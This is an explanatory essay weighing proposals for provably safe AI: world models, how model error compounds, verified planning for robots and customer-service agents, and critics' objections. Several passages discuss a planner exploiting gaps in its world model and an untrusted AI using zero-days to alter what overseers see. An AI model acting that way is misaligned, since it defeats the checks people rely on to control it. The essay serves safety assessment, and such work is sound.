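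In one scenario, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room, one at a time. Two of the possible pairs can't be left alone together because of family conflicts. One participant was surprised by a plan that brought someone back to the waiting room. Bringing someone back works here, as it does in the old puzzle about the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The participant had overlooked this strategy, and the model didn't need fixing.

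Twelve people tried the system and rated its plans better than those of a language model without the checks. They also found the system more useful and satisfying. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the plans were correct. The sliders also weaken the guarantee, because the system is less likely to check a rule the user has marked as flexible. One participant set the rule against patients travelling alone to 70 percent.

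A user who approves rules in English can still miss mistakes in the formulas. The paper's formula for the counselling rule appears to require that the conflicting pairs not be in the waiting room together *until* all four people are there. But everyone starts in the waiting room, so the formula is satisfied at the start and restricts nothing afterwards. A user who saw only the English version would have no reason to object.

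### Plans for household robots

Wu and colleagues' household system, which asks the user about missing facts, has a richer world model. Its ontology covers materials and hazards as well as the robot's actions. A language model drafted safety rules from published documents, citing the sentences it relied on, and a human expert accepted or corrected each rule. This produced 92 rules in two days.

When a plan fails the check, the system gives the reason, for example that the pot is metal and the microwave is on. In simulated homes, no plan led to a hazardous action, and the robot achieved 77.3 percent of its goals, compared with 63.4 percent when the system rejected plans without giving a reason. Without a verifier, a language model took hazardous actions in 11.9 percent of cases, which fell to 0.9 percent when it received the safety rules as text. So most of the reduction in hazardous actions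 came from giving the model the rules, and the verifier eliminated the rest.

Wu and colleagues gave the verifier scene descriptions that people had corrected by hand. The descriptions the system produced from images were only 76.3 percent accurate. When the researchers added contradictions, such as an object made of both plastic and metal, the system detected them and asked a question. It would have no reason to ask about a metal pot it had confidently labelled as ceramic, or a bottle of bleach it had missed. The ontology also leaves out continuous physics such as friction, so it can't represent a robot slipping on a wet floor.

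### Following the rules and being safe

Soteria's world model describes what each tool requires and returns, but little of what happens to people afterwards. An agent can obey all 24 airline rules and still cancel a customer's flight at the request of someone who has stolen the customer's login. The model cannot represent that harm. This limitation matters less when the company mainly wants its agent to follow policy, since most of the relevant facts are in the company's database.

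The limitation is much more serious for a physical agent. The hospital could write a tool contract for the cart's corridor trip, with the precondition that the cart is at the pharmacy and the postcondition that it arrives at the ward. Dafny could then prove that a delivery plan meets every contract, even though the model contains no visitors. If the cart hit someone and stopped, the monitor would detect the failed postcondition and abort the plan only after the collision.

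## Judging what the guarantee is worth

Suppose a company offers the hospital a delivery cart with a proof that the risk of a collision is at most 1 percent per shift, and the hospital asks an assessor how far to rely on the proof. A proof checker has already confirmed that the theorem follows from its assumptions, so the assessor has to find out how likely those assumptions are to fail and what would happen if they did. Several critics think nobody will be able to answer these questions well for the tasks that matter most.

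### How model error adds up

According to the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at any step. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000.

A shift lasts 40 steps, and the chance of a model error during it is at most 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9 percent. The assessor has to add this to the 1 percent risk that the company's proof already allows. The total risk could therefore be as high as 4.9 percent, nearly five times the advertised figure.

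Reducing the model's share to 0.001 per shift would require an ε of about one in 40,000. Showing this from experience, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 120,000 steps without a model error. At three shifts a day, that is nearly three years, during which nobody could change the building much.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε at every step, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 doors on a route is locked, and nobody knows which. At each door, taken alone, the model has a 0.001 chance of being wrong. But a plan that goes through all 1,000 doors is certain to fail, because the chance that the next door is locked rises with each open door and reaches 100 percent if the first 999 are open. If the assessor knows only the separate chances, the best available bound is 1 − nε, which is 0.90 after 100 steps and zero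 after 1,000.

Errors can also be less damaging than the formula suggests. If the only doubt is whether the company used the right floor plan, and there is one chance in 1,000 that it didn't, the guarantee is 0.999 however long the plan is. The formula also treats every model error as a violation, even a harmless one, such as a wrong estimate of how long the lift takes.

An ε means little unless we know how long a step is. In the cart's delivery model, a step is a whole trip. A braking model might use steps of a hundredth of a second. With ε = 0.001, its guarantee would fall to 0.37 in ten seconds.

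An ε that the company measured on ordinary deliveries may also be far too low for a night trip through the basement.

Shorter plans help somewhat. Kolly and Segerie explain that in davidad's architecture, a narrow agent might run for a minute and the top-level policy for a week before people could restart everything. Restarting limits how far an error can spread before someone notices it. It doesn't help with an error that does irreversible harm within the minute, and the chance of meeting such an error keeps growing over a year of restarts.

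### Whether the world is too complex

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says proponents haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

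Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check that its onboard software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

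Dickson concludes that developers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour, over short periods. He also says proponents believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0 percent. This isn't fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure and makes every guarantee relative to a model. But a buyer who hears the word "guarantee" may well think it means the system will never fail.

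In the comments on his 2022 proposal, davidad says he once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's related work on similar grounds, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world because the map is not the territory. He later came to think that good enough models are plausible, though probably only with credal sets.

In one of three replies to the objection about complexity, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty that somebody has noticed, but Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that credal sets don't help with facts nobody has thought of.

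They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough for a good world model. This argument doesn't quite work. Such a system needs to understand only one route to its goal and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route the world model allows. The system's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network that nobody can read, in which case its success wouldn't give people a model they could audit.

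Proponents also reply, correctly, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, but strategies differ in which assumptions someone has to write down. A test drive in the real corridor automatically includes the wet floor and the fire door, whereas a proof covers them only if a modeller included them. An assessor should want both a real-world test and a proof.

Dalrymple later argued that the best scientific theories are short. That is convincing for the laws of motion, but the hospital's floor plan and visiting hours aren't scientific laws. The hospital model was wrong because it left out the fire door, not because of any dispute about physics.

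Estimates of the cost of a broad world model also vary widely. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad considered it one of the largest scientific projects in history, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A sceptical commenter on their post found the collider comparison very implausible. Kolly and Segerie are somewhat encouraged that people have already built *Microsoft Flight Simulator* and *The Sims*. The comparison with games is weak, because a game can model people inaccurately without anyone getting hurt.

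Even an imperfect model can make people much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving that any bridge would stand. So complexity is a reason to demand wide safety margins for machines in a controlled setting, but not to give up on models. The replies don't show, however, that an adequate model is possible for an AI that acts across a whole society.

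### Biology and starting conditions

Someone with perfect knowledge of physics still wouldn't know what is inside a particular patient. Dickson gives two examples to show how much information is missing. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take over a billion terabytes.

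Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote, where they propose inferring the starting conditions from observations and leaving a wide margin for what remains unknown. Dickson complains that they don't explain how to do this, and the criticism is fair for biology.

However, his examples assume that a proof about a body requires a simulation of it, when a simpler fact is often enough. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a frictionless spring can ever move, so nobody has to calculate its path. Kolly and Segerie report a similar example from davidad, that people can protect their hearing without understanding music by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

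The dispute about DNA synthesisers depends on which claim someone wants to prove. *Provably safe systems*, the 2023 proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, calls for building safety into physical infrastructure as well as AI. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, and Hatfield-Dodds says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that nobody needs to prove this, because the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens.

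The commenter is right about the narrower question, since a program can compare an order with a list. But Dickson also quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as proposing a much broader goal, which is to bound the "risk of harmful applications" of a sequence. A machine proven to block every sequence on the list could still make a new virus that isn't on it. A stricter machine could make only sequences already known to be safe, but it would be useless for much of the research that people buy synthesisers for.

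Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine they have matches the one described in the proof. Its wiring could differ from the design, or someone could have replaced a part. He thinks the only solution is continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware and source code, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Sensors that erase a machine's cryptographic keys when someone opens the case would help, but the sensors need inspection too. A customer using a chatbot on the internet can't tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering. The hospital is better off, because its engineers can weigh the cart and measure its stopping distance every morning.

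He expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped with models, and thought that major help with the whole task might require superintelligence. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, and it can write accurate models of unfamiliar games from a few recordings. But modelling human cells requires measurements that nobody has made, and AI can't supply them by writing models faster.

### People in the model

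Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can cover everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, but this limits what the agent can do. The table shows how large a gap the cart needs in front of it under different assumptions about a visitor who approaches head-on. The cart takes 0.95 seconds and 0.86 metres to stop.

| What the model allows the visitor to do | Gap needed |
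|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.86 m |
| Walk at up to 1.3 m/s | 2.1 m |
| Run at up to 5 m/s | 5.6 m |

If the model includes the possibility that people run, the cart will hardly move during visiting hours. If it includes only walking, the cart can do its job, but the proof does not cover a child who runs towards it. The assessor should ask which assumption the company made and how often people run in that corridor.

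Even a parked cart can't meet a requirement that nobody ever touches it, because a visitor can walk into it. The hospital could instead require that the cart has stopped before any contact. Meeting that rule depends much less on what people choose to do, and the reply works best for requirements like this.

Modelling people as able to do anything works badly when a plan relies on their cooperation. The designers of the TCAS collision-avoidance system assumed that pilots would obey it. Without that assumption, they couldn't have proved that the system prevents collisions, because two pilots who ignore it can still collide. Advice, teaching and negotiation are harder still. The possible reactions to a sentence include disastrous ones, so an agent that had to prove its words harmless under every reaction could say almost nothing. Modelling people this way may protect bystanders, but it can't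 certify most of what people would like to use a talking AI for.

### Pressure from the planner

The commenter who reduced davidad's plan to a theorem about strawberries worried that a system able to find the policy would also tend to exploit any gap in the theorem. For example, suppose one in 10,000 plans that pass the check would cause harm in reality. If the hospital chose a passing plan at random, the risk of harm would be 0.0001. But a planner that has generated a million passing plans could choose any of about 100 harmful ones, and the proof doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

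How much harm an error in the model can do depends on the planner's information and goals. A planner with access only to the model can exploit an error by accident but can't recognize it. Like the Doom agent that stopped imaginary fireballs, it will usually produce a plan that doesn't work. A failed plan can still hurt someone, for example if it was meant to deliver antibiotics. A planner that also has information about the real hospital and has harmful goals could deliberately choose a plan that looks harmless only because the model omits a fire door.

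Davidad's answer is to use a convex set of models, at least one of which should predict the harm. He also considered whether an AI could work out that the true physics differs from the best current theory, and exploit the difference. He expected few such cases, because even a very capable reasoner couldn't settle most open questions in physics from the known data. That seems plausible for fundamental physics, but the gaps in a hospital's model are mostly ordinary facts, and a general-purpose AI may know many that the modellers forgot.

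Another comment on the 2022 post warned that such proposals risk "playing shell games with the generator of large effects on the world", or moving the dangerous work from one component to another without making it safe.

Davidad responded to a related criticism by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, of Eric Drexler's plan to divide AI into separate services. Drexler's work inspired the Open Agency Architecture. Soares expected that either the services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

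davidad replied that the general intelligence would be in the planning component, where formal specifications and model checking would constrain it. The world model would mostly organise science that people already understand, while the planner would do the engineering, which needs superhuman ingenuity. He accepted that this avoids the problem of building an AI that humanity could trust forever, and said he aimed to gain time until someone solves it. Soares remained sceptical of the technical hopes, but Kolly and Segerie quote him as saying that davidad was in the "rare position" of having a plan that might be feasible if those hopes proved correct.

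An untrusted AI can't change the checker's answer unless the checker has a bug, so Davidad has the better argument about the proof. But no amount of checking prevents a planner from using a fact that the model omits, and here the critics have the stronger case. Running the planner is therefore still dangerous, and its operators have to contain it even though its output comes with a proof. They can also narrow its choice of plans, for example by giving it only problems with exactly one right answer or by limiting it to kinds of plan that people have already tried.

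### Unknown flaws in computers

A commenter on the explanation by Kolly and Segerie asked about a very small task, showing on a screen which program a computer is running. An AI might use a *zero-day*, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about, to change what the screen shows. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day. If not, would people have to verify all the software and hardware, and would verified computers cost about the same as ordinary ones?

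The commenter suggested a third possibility, a cautious model that treats anything unusual as a possible zero-day. The hospital could do this for the server that schedules deliveries. If the model allows the server to send the cart any command at any time, the proof depends only on the small controller that applies the brakes, which engineers can verify. The server could still send the cart to the wrong ward, but the cart wouldn't run anyone over.

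The other option, verifying the software, is much more practical than it was when the commenter asked in 2023. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that much real code is simple enough for basic proof techniques, even though, as critics sometimes point out, no algorithm can decide what every program will do. AI can now write such proofs in bulk, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows.

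Flaws still turn up in code the proofs don't cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes bugs around the verified Lean compression library, whose unverified code read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking the size. It also cites a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

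This objection has weakened more than the others, at least for computers that the hospital owns. It remains strong for agents that act across the internet, where they can reach millions of unverified machines. If the model assumed that each of these machines could do anything, an agent would not be allowed to send most messages.

### Competing with unrestricted AI

Even if verified planning works, it may cover too few tasks to matter. One sceptic of davidad's plan doubted that people could build and run a provably safe robot factory, and thought an AI would need to do at least that to be useful. The sceptic also asked how the plan would handle household chores, or software that people run on their own computers. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit, verified software to keep falling short of machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI to answering questions isn't a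 stable solution either, because anyone can repeatedly ask it what to do next and have a robot carry out the answers.

Delay is another drawback. Kolly and Segerie estimated that major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Yoshua Bengio, reports that critics also worry about delay with Bengio's Scientist AI, which they think could arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

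Davidad replied in a 2023 essay, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, that the system doesn't have to do everything. People could specify that no catastrophe occurs, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, which would give humanity more time. But Kolly and Segerie note that davidad was optimistic about finding a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks, while the system might have to exert great influence for decades.

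This objection still stands against the approach as a plan for the whole world. Dalrymple's estimate that 5 to 12 percent of GDP comes from suitable tasks is a guess, and he no longer expects the international agreement that would have made a limited but safe AI competitive. The objection is much less relevant to the hospital, which is comparing the cart with a porter and a trolley.

Critics also asked for small demonstrations. In a later review of the plan, a co-author of the 2023 explanation regretted that nobody had built even a toy version with credal sets, such as a simplified *Super Mario*, although the post had suggested one. The reviewer gave this as the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. Researchers have since built systems that check plans for customer-service agents and simulated household robots, but those systems use yes-or-no rules and don't test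 davidad's central idea of proving safety across a set of probabilistic models.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor could put these questions to anyone who presents a proof of safety:

1. What does the theorem state in plain words, and for how long does it hold? "No collisions" might mean no contact with the front bumper during one shift.
2. How often is the model wrong, per hour of operation, and how do you know? The evidence should come from situations like those the plan will create.
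3. Which real events does the model rule out? Ask to see the list, and ask a porter what is missing from it.
4. Who looked for errors in the model, and how many of the errors that you planted did they find?
5. What do you assume people will do, and what happens if they don't?
6. How many plans did the planner consider, and what did it know about the real world that isn't in the model?
7. Which software and hardware does the proof take for granted?
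8. How can I confirm that this machine, with today's parts and software, is the one in the proof?
9. If an assumption fails during operation, what will detect it, and can the system still stop safely?
10. How much safer is this than a simpler precaution, such as a lower speed limit or a separate lane for carts?
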